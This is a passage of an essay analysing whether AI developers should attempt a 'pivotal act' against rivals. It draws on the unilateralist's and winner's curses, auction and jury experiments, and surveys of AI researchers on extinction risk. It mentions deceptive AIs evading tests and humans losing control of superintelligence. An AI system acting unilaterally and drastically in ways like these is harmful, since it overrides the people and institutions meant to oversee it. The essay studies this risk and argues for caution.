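Two steps explain the figure for four agents. First, half of the variation in the estimates is noise, so an agent with an estimate of 1 should expect a true value of only 0.5. Second, if the other three estimates all fell below 1, the agent should lower its expectation from 0.5 to zero, which leaves it indifferent between acting and holding back. With two agents, an estimate of 0.54 drops to 0.27 in the first step and to zero in the second.

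The higher bar prevents many harmful actions while blocking fairly few beneficial ones. With four agents and a true value of −1, raising the bar from zero to 1 cuts the chance that somebody goes ahead from 49.9% to 8.8%. If the true value is +1, all four wrongly hold back 6.3% of the time under the higher bar and almost never under the lower one.

Assuming that the average attempt has a value of zero may be generous for pivotal acts. If the average is −1 and the other assumptions stay the same, even a team with no rivals needs an estimate above 1 before it acts. Allowing for other teams' refusals raises that threshold further.

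To use the model, a team also has to know how many others could act, which is hard if some projects are secret. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often do the full calculation, because human reasoning is limited and the value of an initiative can rarely be expressed as a single number. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* suggests a cruder fallback, which is to require more confidence, more expected value and less risk than usual before acting, but acknowledges that this doesn't specify the thresholds.

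### When every team makes the correction

The binary example assumed that the other teams act whenever their own results are favourable. But if one team can reason about the decisive case, the others can too.

*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a forum post about the game theory of the unilateralist's curse, describes a scientist deciding whether to publish a dangerous paper. Her own evidence favours publishing. But her choice matters only if all her colleagues stay silent, which would suggest that they think publishing is a bad idea, so she decides to stay silent too. Her colleagues, however, must have reasoned the same way and would stay silent whatever their evidence. She then can't learn anything from their silence, so she is free to publish. But her colleagues will have thought of that as well and would also feel free to publish, so their silence would again be evidence against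 publishing.

*Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) shows that requiring a unanimous jury to convict can produce high rates of both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and that a bigger jury may convict more innocent people. A juror's vote matters only if everyone else votes guilty, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence has a reason to vote guilty too. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure. A pivotal act stays undone only if every team holds back, so a team that favours acting, like the juror who leans towards innocence, has a reason to go along with the others.

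*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* applies this result to the unilateralist's curse and looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only their own. In the symmetric equilibrium it derives, agents with unfavourable evidence never act, and those with favourable evidence act with some probability σ.

Take the post's example of 15 agents whose evidence is 75% accurate and who want to act if the chance that the act is good exceeds 50%. Any one agent holds back with probability 1 − 0.75σ if the act is good and 1 − 0.25σ if it is bad. An agent with favourable evidence will leave its choice to chance only if the decisive case puts it at exactly even odds. Its own evidence gives odds of 3 to 1, and there are 14 other agents, so

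3 × [(1 − 0.75σ) / (1 − 0.25σ)]^14 = 1.

The solution is σ = 0.1455, so each agent with favourable evidence acts about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody carries out a bad act is

1 − (1 − 0.25 × 0.1455)^15 = 43%.

The table compares this with two other ways the 15 agents might decide. The last column assumes that good and bad acts are equally common.

| How the 15 agents decide | A bad act happens | A good act doesn't happen | Average error |
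|---|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own evidence | 98.7% | almost never | 49.3% |
| Each follows the equilibrium | 42.6% | 17.7% | 30.2% |
| One agent decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The equilibrium is much better than naive action, but worse than letting one agent decide and ignoring the other 14. A majority vote would do better still. Adding agents hardly changes the equilibrium results. As their number grows without limit, the chance of a bad act approaches 42% and the chance of missing a good one approaches 19%. The accuracy of the evidence and the level of confidence agents require matter far more. If the evidence were 95% accurate and agents wanted to be at least 90% sure, a large group would carry out a bad act 4% of the time but miss a good one 45% of the time.

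How far a team should discount its confidence depends on how its rivals decide. Suppose a team is 75% confident that the act is good, but 14 rivals have all declined. If the rivals naively considered only their own evidence, the odds that the act is good are worse than one in a million. In equilibrium, the same 14 refusals only lower the team's confidence to 50%, because most rivals with favourable evidence would have declined anyway. If the rivals are so cautious that they would never act, the team should stay at 75%. A team will be too cautious if it assumes its rivals are naive when they have already discounted their own confidence.

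The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist’s Curse*, proved that the best strategy for identical agents who can't communicate is always an equilibrium. But if that strategy involves randomising, a single agent can change its probabilities without making the expected outcome worse. A team that is supposed to act 15% of the time therefore loses nothing by acting every time, as long as nobody else does the same. If several teams do this, they are close to acting naively again. Armstrong adds that agents might do better if they could take different roles, as they do in the last row of the table.

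It is also hard to imagine a company's board deciding at random whether to attempt a pivotal act. When evidence comes in degrees, a high bar serves the same purpose without randomness. The team acts only if its evidence is unusually strong, and it definitely prefers to act when the evidence is above the bar and to refrain when it is below.

Talking to the other teams could remove much of the puzzle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* assumes that agents know nothing about one another's evidence. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds communication and mistrials to the jury model, and finds conditions under which jurors do best by voting as their own evidence suggests. Five companies would find it harder to talk openly than twelve jurors would, because they would have to reveal how powerful their AIs are and how they might use them. A team that admitted to considering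 a pivotal act would also be warning everyone the act was meant to stop.

### Choosing among one's own plans

A team that has compared several plans has probably overestimated the one that looks best, and it should also correct for this, even if no other team exists. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options each have a true value of 0, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average.

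The remedy is to treat the estimates as uncertain. *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* explains Smith and Winkler's method, which is to start with a prior distribution for the true values, specify how accurate the estimates are, and combine the two using Bayes' rule. This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls each estimate towards the prior average, and does so more strongly when the estimate is noisy.

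Suppose a team compares four plans. The plans' true values average −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the team's errors have the same standard deviation. The best-looking plan will have an estimated value of 0.46 on average, which seems good enough to act on. Shrinkage moves that estimate halfway back to −1, giving −0.27, which is what plans chosen this way are actually worth on average. If the team's prior and its view of its own accuracy are correct, shrinkage completely removes the error from choosing among its own estimates.

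The prior is hard to get right. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, that also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which data on many similar cases help set the prior for each one. That works for charities or medical trials, but nobody has a collection of past pivotal acts. A team would have to choose the prior itself, and an optimistic team would probably choose an optimistic one.

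Even perfect shrinkage doesn't account for the other teams' decisions not to act. In the threshold model of Bostrom and colleagues, where the prior average is zero, shrinkage halves every estimate, so positive estimates stay positive. A team that makes only this correction will therefore act in exactly the same cases as a team that makes no correction.

Shrinking its confidence toward a sound prior is enough for a team only if the value of its attempt depends solely on its own AI and is unrelated to the value of other teams' attempts. In that case, a rival's refusal would give the team no new information. Real attempts would be only partly independent. The quality of a team's AI is largely specific to that team, but every team faces the same questions about how hard alignment is, whether the tests can detect a deceptive AI, and how the world would fare without a pivotal act. Refusals should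 lower a team's confidence to the extent that they reflect other teams' answers to those shared questions.

### Disagreement between equals

A team might accept this arithmetic but object that it treats the other teams as equals. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved a theorem that makes this objection harder to defend. It shows that rational people with the same prior beliefs must reach the same conclusion if they have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If one team in the binary example announces 75% and another announces 25%, both should move to 50%.

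Bostrom and colleagues are cautious about applying the theorem. Making everyone's honest estimate common knowledge is hard for the same reasons that sharing data is, and a team can always reply that its rivals started from the wrong priors. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), argued that a team making this reply must also believe that its own prior came from a process that tracked the truth, and that its rivals' priors did not. If the team's founder would have been much more pessimistic about alignment had he happened to study under a different supervisor, he has no good reason to favour the prior he ended up with, because his choice of supervisor had no effect on how hard alignment is.

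Philosophers have a similar debate about peers, meaning people who are equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about a question. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads, where one gets $43 each and the other gets $45. He takes the conciliatory view that both should become much less confident, because they have been equally reliable in the past. Others, including Thomas Kelly, reply that it matters who reasoned correctly from the evidence, and that the friend who did the sum properly needn't lower their confidence as much. It may be right that a team with sound reasoning should hold firm, but this is hard for an acting team to apply, because a team with unsound reasoning will think the advice applies to it too.

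Deference also has a drawback, because it can make agreement less informative. A contributor to *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, an online discussion, cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who finds forecasters who don't usually agree and becomes more confident when they do. This works only if people seriously consider that the group may be wrong, which pressure to conform discourages. In the binary example, three independent favourable results make it 96% likely that the act is good. If the second and third teams copied the first, the probability stays at 75%, but an outsider can't tell the two cases apart.

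Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection well with their slogan "comply in action, defy in thought." A team can still believe that a pivotal act is a good idea, and tell everyone so, without carrying it out, and the others can still use its dissent as evidence. People may find it hard to keep arguing for something they have promised not to do, but the objection is much weaker against a rule about actions than against a rule about beliefs.

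### Whether a team can claim to know better

Yudkowsky himself makes the best-known case against deference in this debate in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He criticises what he calls modest epistemology, the idea that people should defer to average or expert opinion because they have no special reason to trust themselves. He thinks a crowd deserves trust when its members have both the knowledge and the incentive to get the answer right, as traders do with short-term share prices. In other areas, experts may keep making the same mistake for years because nobody gains by correcting it.

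One of Yudkowsky's examples is the Bank of Japan. He sided with economists who thought it was creating too little money, and he argued that its decision-makers had little to gain personally from a better policy. Japan later changed course and its economy improved. Another example is his wife's winter depression, which ordinary light boxes hadn't cured. He filled their home with far more light than the standard treatment used, and it helped. He recommends running experiments, making bets and admitting mistakes quickly. He does not conclude that people should generally trust themselves over experts.

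An acting team could use this argument too. Its rivals' managers would risk prison and the ruin of their companies if they attempted a pivotal act, and would personally gain little more from saving the world themselves than from somebody else saving it. Their refusals may therefore be poor evidence about whether the act is good. This argument is reasonable, and the 44% figure above already partly accounts for it.

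But showing that the other teams had bad reasons to decline can at most return the team's confidence to 75%, because it doesn't give the team any new reason to act. If the team misread its own test results, that error remains, and if it picked the best of twenty plans, it still has to allow for that. The same suspicion about incentives applies to the team. Its staff may have joined to do something historic, and its leaders may want to run the world afterwards.

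A team might go further and claim to understand alignment better than its rivals. That claim is circular if it rests on the reasoning in dispute. Conciliatory philosophers such as Christensen hold that when two people disagree, each should judge the other's reliability without relying on that reasoning. If two friends split a bill and get different shares, the one who got $43 can't dismiss the other by insisting that the answer is $43. Likewise, a team can't call its rivals bad at alignment because they failed to see that its AI is safe. It could fairly point out that a rival never saw the main evidence, or that the rival's lawyers made the decision.

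The weight of a team's claim to understand alignment better than its rivals depends on how often a mistaken team could make the same claim. Suppose 90% of teams that are right, and 60% of those that are wrong, could sincerely make it. The claim then multiplies the odds that the team is right by 1.5. In the case of four independent refusals, it raises the team's confidence from 3.6% to 5.3%. To get back to even odds, the team would need a claim that right teams could make 27 times as often as wrong ones. Neither feeling sure nor having a plausible explanation of why everyone else is too timid would meet that standard.

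Yudkowsky's own examples pass this test more easily because events could have shown that he was wrong. If the extra lamps had failed, he would have found out within weeks and lost a few hundred dollars. Japan could have reversed its policy. A team that overrules its rivals about a pivotal act may get no such correction, so it needs evidence that it knows better before it acts. The best candidates are facts that its rivals would have accepted before the disagreement began, such as a series of earlier disputes with them about how AIs would behave in which the team was usually right.

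## What experiments and auctions show about correcting for selection

If people corrected for the selection effect on their own, nobody would need to tell an acting team to discount its confidence. Economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with auctions, because a bidder who ignores the winner's curse loses money that researchers can measure.

### Jars of coins

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran sealed-bid auctions with 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class bid on four items, such as a jar of 800 pennies or 200 large paper clips valued at four cents each. Every item was worth $8, but the students didn't know this. The highest bidder would pay the bid and receive the item's value in cash. Students also estimated each item's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate. They knew the size of their bidding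 group, which ranged from 4 to 26, and got no results until all four auctions were over.

The students' average estimate was $5.13, far below the true value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so winners lost about $2 on average. Similarly, AI developers could be too pessimistic about their AIs on average while the developer that attempts a pivotal act is too optimistic.

A handful of wildly inflated bids pulled up the overall average. In 22 of the 48 auctions, the winning bid was below $8 when Bazerman and Samuelson averaged it over every group they could have drawn from the class. This makes the experiment weaker evidence about the ordinary bidder, but it matters less for the unilateralist's curse, where one badly mistaken team can cause the harm alone.

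Most students did bid below their estimates. According to the equation that Bazerman and Samuelson fitted to the individual bids, a student who thought an item was worth $5 would typically bid about $3.65. The trouble is that this discount barely changed when it should have. Each additional bidder lowered a student's bid by less than a cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from nothing, and each extra dollar of uncertainty about the value lowered it by three cents. To stop winners from doing worse as auctions became larger and items harder to value, everyone would have had to bid about 18 cents less per additional bidder and $3.61 less per dollar of uncertainty. (These last two figures are rough, because they come from an equation that explains only 18% of the variation in winning bids.)

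A team planning a pivotal act could make the same mistake by lowering its confidence ten points out of modesty, regardless of how many rivals it has or how good its alignment tests are. Competition might even make it less cautious. Bazerman and Samuelson point out that bidders facing many rivals commonly think they must bid closer to their estimate to have any chance of winning. A team with many rivals may likewise feel it has to act sooner.

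### Entering a crowded market

Camerer and Lovallo studied a different failure in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). Players in their experiment decided whether to enter a market with only a few places. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50, every other entrant lost $10, and players who stayed out got nothing. With five more entrants than places, the winnings and losses cancel out, and with six more, entrants as a group lose money.

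Chance decided the ranking in some rounds, and a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, decided it in others. Players didn't learn their ranks until the end. Because the same people played both kinds of round, Camerer and Lovallo could separate players' confidence in their own skill from a general taste for gambling. More people entered when skill counted. The difference was much larger in sessions where recruiters had told volunteers beforehand that skill would affect their earnings.

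Those volunteers were presumably good at trivia, or thought they were, but so were their rivals. Camerer and Lovallo called the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect, in which people compare themselves with the general population when their actual rivals have selected themselves for the same strength. Many entrants predicted that so many people would enter that entrants as a group would lose money, but they misjudged who those people would be and expected to make money themselves.

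An AI company could make this mistake by comparing its safety work with that of the whole industry. The companies able to attempt a pivotal act would be a small and unusual part of the industry, and some of them would have joined the race because they also thought they would be more careful than the others. A company could therefore be more careful than the average developer without being more careful than these rivals.

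Actual entrepreneurs also rate their own chances above those of others. When Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 of them in the 1980s, 81% put their own chance of success at 70% or more, but only 39% said the same of a business like theirs. A third were certain they would succeed.

Researchers still disagree about why people enter. Grieco and Hogarth argue that people like taking uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, even if they aren't overconfident, and they report an experiment that supports this. They also found reference group neglect. If they are right about the motive, a team might still act after estimating its chances more accurately, because part of the attraction is betting on its own ability. In later market-entry experiments, too many people entered contests based on easy tasks and fewer entered those based on difficult ones, which fits Moore and Healy's finding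 that people rank themselves too high mainly when a task seems easy.

### Jurors who hold back

People sometimes take into account that their vote matters only when it decides the outcome. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave each member a private clue that was right 70% of the time. The groups voted on a choice equivalent to convicting or acquitting a defendant. Some groups needed a majority to convict and others needed a unanimous vote, and some had a discussion stage before voting.

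Under the unanimity rule, a single juror can acquit, so a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who takes this into account has a reason to vote guilty even when her own clue points to innocence. Among jurors with an innocent clue, about 36% voted guilty in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, compared with equilibrium predictions of 31% and 65%.

The table shows how often a guilty defendant would go free at these voting rates, assuming that jurors with a guilty clue always vote guilty. Letting a guilty defendant go free is the mistake that corresponds to a harmful pivotal act.

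| How jurors with an innocent clue vote | Guilty defendant goes free, three jurors | Guilty defendant goes free, six jurors |
|---|---|---|
| Always to acquit | 66% | 88% |
| As people did in the experiment | 47% | 64% |
| As in equilibrium | 50% | 48% |

The groups of three slightly overcorrected for the selection effect. The groups of six went about 60% of the way from naive voting to equilibrium. Unlike the MBA students, jurors adjusted to the size of their group, but not enough.

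*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites this experiment as evidence that people can behave quite rationally in such settings, and the table partly supports this. But the jurors knew exactly how often clues were right, how many other people were voting and that everyone's clue was equally good, whereas a team considering a pivotal act would have to guess all three.

### Oil companies

The winner's curse first came to attention through oil leases. Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, employees of the oil company Arco, described it in a 1971 paper that AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'* calls seminal. *On Competitive Bidding* (Oren and Williams, 1975) supported their account with a formal model and showed that it applies much more generally. Thaler (1988) quotes the remark that a company may feel fine if it wins a tract against two or three others, but should feel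 ill if it wins against 50.

Capen and his colleagues looked into this because the industry seemed to be earning little in the Gulf of Mexico. Leaving out the years before 1950, when land was cheaper, they estimated that its investments there had paid less than a credit union would have. They asked whether poor estimates, bad timing or bad luck could be to blame.

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003), in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, reached a more favorable conclusion. They studied federal auctions held between 1954 and 1970 for the right to look for oil and gas in offshore areas where nobody had drilled. Before a sale, six companies would typically share the cost of a $12 million seismic survey, and each would then interpret the results itself. Their interpretations varied considerably, so they could disagree about which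 tracts were promising. AI developers who run similar tests on similar systems may also interpret their results differently.

Hendricks and colleagues compared the bids with what the tracts turned out to be worth. Companies bid less than they expected a tract to be worth, and less aggressively when it had more than six potential bidders. Their bids on those tracts were consistent with equilibrium. The data didn't fit a model in which companies ignored what they could infer from winning. But on tracts with six or fewer potential bidders, companies overbid because they overestimated what the tracts were worth. Bidding below an estimate corrects for being the most optimistic bidder, but it doesn't reliably correct an estimate that would have been too high anyway.

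The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Companies that compete hard and bid sensibly should earn only ordinary returns, and a company can be disappointed with its leases without having overpaid. Bazerman and Samuelson cite estimates from the 1970s that the government had received roughly the full value of the tracts it sold. Arco had been using its own bidding model since 1965, so at least one bidder was correcting for the winner's curse before the first paper on it appeared.

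Other lease data is more mixed. *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions* (1987) covers offshore sales from 1954 to 1969 and reports strong support for auction theory where one bidder was better informed than the rest, but less conclusive evidence where bidders had similar information. Martin, Pesendorfer and Shannon found that bidders for oil and gas leases in New Mexico systematically bid too little, given how the leases turned out. Experienced bidders may learn to discount too heavily, or these bidders may have been colluding, which would also lower bids.

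### Practice, feedback and losses

Oil companies had far more chances to learn than the MBA students did. The federal government held a succession of sales, each usually offering well over 100 tracts. When officials opened the bids, they announced each amount and who had offered it, so a company that bid $10 million for a tract learned the same day if nobody else had bid more than $2 million. It then had five years to explore the tract and learn what was there. A company that kept overpaying would have had less money for the next sale, so some of the sensible bidding may come from careless bidders dropping out.

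Capen later recalled, in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved*, that his team used the discounting model for 35 years, changing only the method of computation. He said it gave reasonable projections of how many leases the company would buy and how much it would spend, which he took as proof of the model's assumptions.

Practice in the laboratory also helps, up to a point. New bidders lose heavily at first and then lose less. In a study by John Kagel and Dan Levin, quoted in Oil & Gas Journal's *How to Estimate Worth of Minor Value Oil, Gas Producing Properties*, bidders made steady profits until the researchers increased their number to six or seven, and then the winner's curse returned. The bidders had apparently learned how much to discount their bids in small auctions without learning why, so they didn't know to discount more in large ones.

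Professional experience doesn't always carry over to unfamiliar settings either. In a 1989 study by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, construction executives bidding in laboratory auctions fell for the winner's curse much as students did. The researchers suggested that the executives avoided it at work by using rules of thumb specific to their industry, which didn't help in the laboratory. AI developers have plenty of practice deciding whether a model is ready for release, but that may not prepare them to decide whether to use one to shut down all other developers' models.

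Teams can't learn to judge a pivotal act through repeated attempts and useful feedback. If the act works, no team needs to attempt another, and if it fails badly enough, no team can. A team that holds back may never find out whether that was the right decision. The losses from a failed act would be enormous, but oil companies learned from their losses because they could survive them and bid again.

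A team could still learn from other people's experience. Arco's employees worked out their correction with probability theory and simulations, and a team today can read about the winner's curse in an afternoon. But it can't check whether its discount is the right size. Arco could compare its projections with hundreds of results, while the team would have to decide how many rivals to count, estimate how noisy its tests are, and act on the resulting discount.

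### A direct test of the unilateralist's curse

*It Only Takes One: The Psychology of Unilateral Decisions*, a 2024 preprint by Lewis and colleagues, tests the unilateralist's curse itself. Baldava's *Unilateralist* is a computer replication of one of its games, and the model's description on Modeling Commons, where it is hosted, gives the rules. One of two boxes contains a reward. Each member of a group receives a signal about where the reward is and decides privately whether to impose box B on everyone. The group opens box A unless at least one member imposes box B.

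The preprint combines games like this one, played by members of the public, with hypothetical scenarios put to professionals, including doctors, elected policymakers and AI researchers. Lewis and colleagues found that people generally imposed their choice too often, going ahead when an option looked only slightly better on their own information, even though others might know more. People also disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes held them back from imposing even options that looked good. This reluctance reduced the tendency to impose too often when few people could impose a choice and the stakes were high.

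Few teams could attempt a pivotal act and the stakes are very high, so this result is somewhat reassuring. But fear of blame is a poor substitute for the correct inference, because it doesn't depend on how many other teams declined or how good their evidence was. It can also push a team to act, because a team that expects a rival's AI to kill everyone may feel more responsible for doing nothing than for trying and failing. The people who start organisations to carry out pivotal acts are likely to feel this most strongly.

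### From students to an expert team

Students bidding on paper clips show what people do when nobody has taught them about the winner's curse and little is at stake. An expert team would think for longer, know more mathematics, and could hire someone to work through the decisive case, so the students' results don't show that it would do as badly. But the students had an easier problem, because they knew how many people they were bidding against and each item had a definite value that anyone could have found by counting.

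The evidence from markets is more encouraging about experts, but only about those who have made the same kind of decision many times. Even if bidders for offshore leases had a perfect record, that would show that people can learn to correct for selection, but not whether they can do it correctly at the first attempt. The jurors in groups of six, who made more than half of the correction they needed, are perhaps a better guide to what people can achieve by reasoning when the problem is clearly laid out.

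None of these studies shows how a team would respond if it knew that its rivals had considered the same question and declined. Bazerman and Samuelson expected many winning bidders to stand by their bids even after seeing everyone else's estimates, but they didn't test this. A team considering a pivotal act can run a simple version of the test on itself. Before it knows what its rivals will do, it can write down how confident it would need to be to go ahead with one capable rival, and how confident with nine. If the two numbers are the same, the team is failing to adjust for the number of rivals, as the students did when they bid.

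## What is known about the people who build frontier AI

Unlike the bidders in Bazerman and Samuelson's auctions, whose beliefs about paper clips played no part in their decision to enter, AI developers chose their field, and often their company, partly because of what they believed about AI. A team able to attempt a pivotal act would probably come from one of the companies now building frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. Its members may therefore have been unusually optimistic long before anyone proposed such an act to them.

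Frontier developers seem to expect faster progress than most other AI researchers do, but they don't seem to think AI is less dangerous. Some of them say openly that it could kill everyone. The belief that matters most for a pivotal act is that one's own AI is safer than a rival's. Some company leaders talk as if they believe this, but nobody appears to have surveyed developers about it.

### A gap of two decades

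AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, made an early attempt to measure this kind of selection in its undated analysis *Selection bias from optimistic experts*. The group reasoned that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI research, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. In MIRI's dataset of public predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. The sample was small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers since 2000.

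The gap doesn't measure selection bias alone, because AGI researchers' expertise may also have given them good reason to expect earlier dates. A 20-year gap could come entirely from selection, or from 12 years of selection and eight of real insight. AI Impacts could think of several things besides selection that might push AGI researchers towards early dates, such as wishful thinking, and few that would push them towards later ones. It concluded that the selection bias was probably no larger than the gap. This limit holds only if expertise didn't make AGI researchers' forecasts later. If it had made them five years later, selection and other biases would have to account for 25 years.

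Some of the gap could also come from other AI researchers being too pessimistic, since people who expect little from AGI don't work on it. AI Impacts attributed most of the bias to AGI researchers because they were the much smaller group. If they were a tenth of the field, for example, a 20-year gap would put them 18 years from the field's average and everyone else two years from it.

Later surveys suggest that the early forecasters may have had some insight. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the four surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts has run since 2016. Researchers estimated when machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their estimate moved from 2061 in the first survey to 2042 in the fourth, so the field as a whole shifted 19 years towards the optimists. That could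 mean that the optimists were right, or that their enthusiasm spread. The forecasts also depend heavily on the question. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead, the answer in the fourth survey was 2098.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, still lists selection for optimism among the weaknesses of expert surveys. But all of this concerns when AGI will arrive, and someone who expects it in 2030 may also expect it to be a disaster.

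### Surveys of catastrophic risk

AI Impacts has also asked researchers how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants. AI Impacts conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues. According to Portfolio, 2,052 (about 10%) replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

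*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question put to the audience at a Harvard event.

| Who answered | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answered this question) | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |
| Audience at the Harvard event, beforehand | 40–60% | 50.5% |

The researchers' median doubled, but their mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small change of opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The Harvard audience was far more worried, probably in large part because worried people are more likely to attend an event about existential risk. (Its question also had slightly different wording and came more than two years after the 2023 survey.)

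SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, but 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

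The table has no row for people at frontier companies. AI Impacts' researchers think their survey probably underrepresents them, because these companies now publish less at the venues it sampled from. The largest survey of AI researchers is therefore least informative about the people who could attempt a pivotal act.

### What laboratory staff think

A much smaller study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), does compare the two groups. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of the 182 researchers they invited, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from nonprofits and other businesses.

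Among the 25 participants, most current laboratory staff saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Laboratory staff mentioned that "deep believers" often leave academia to join frontier companies. AI Impacts described this selection, but it didn't make laboratory staff complacent about risk. Twenty participants considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and those with little concern were largely academics. This makes sense, because people who expect AI to stay weak have less to fear from it.

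The sample limits what anyone can conclude. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and ten came through referrals and contacts from an AI safety training programme, which may have favoured people who already thought about catastrophe. Field also developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way.

Some AI lab staff became much more outspoken in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his former employer, of recklessness. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI and had just joined its board, expected people to permanently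 lose control of a superintelligence built without better alignment, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Some researchers outside the companies are less alarmed. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, objects that nobody can prove or disprove such predictions. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, thinks an AI's attempt to make a deadly virus would be more likely to fail than succeed.

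A few people who chose to speak out in the same week can't represent thousands of colleagues. Hubinger works on alignment, and people who think AI will be safe anyway have little reason to make a career of that. Safety researchers may therefore also be self-selected, in their case for pessimism. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This could be because studying the subject makes people worried or because people who are already worried choose to study it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, just as AI Impacts couldn't distinguish insight from optimism.

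A team planning a pivotal act would presumably include many of these worried people, so it might resemble the desperate team described earlier more than the optimist.

### The number that surveys don't ask for

Several founders have put the danger at least as high as their peers do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a 10–25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes an estimate of catastrophe similar to Amodei's, 20%, from Yoshua Bengio, a prominent academic who has warned publicly about AI but, unlike Amodei, does not run a frontier company.

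An overall estimate of the danger can't explain that difference, because it combines the risk from a developer's own AI with the risk from everyone else's. Suppose two founders both put the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and each thinks their own company has an even chance of building a dangerously powerful AI first. One believes the risk is 25% whichever company builds it first. The other believes it is 5% if her company does and 45% if a rival does. They would give AI Impacts the same answer, but only the second has a safety reason to hurry, and she has a much stronger motive to stop her rivals.

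### Being first because rivals are less careful

Tan calls the second founder's reasoning "benevolent preemption," in which a developer speeds up because it thinks its rivals' safety measures are worse than its own. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by three company leaders. Amodei has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk presented his company xAI as a corrective to misaligned competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that AGI developed under American democratic leadership is the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

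Tan attributes all three positions to a belief that one is better at safety than one's rivals. That explanation fits Amodei and Musk better than Altman, who argues mainly about who should hold the power. A developer who shares Altman's reasoning could agree with a rival about every probability and still want to go first.

Coxon describes the same reasoning at Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns* quotes him as saying that people there understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves." He may not be neutral, since he had just left the company in protest. But a commenter on the forum post *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* also describes the circle around Anthropic as more positive about racing than another large group of people who worry about existential risk.

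Tan's model shows how strong this motive can be. If two rivals trust each other's AI as much as their own, the size of a possible catastrophe has no effect on who wants to go first, because both would suffer it whoever deployed. If a developer trusts its own AI more, the smallest prize that makes going first worthwhile is

(*I* − *D* × (π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

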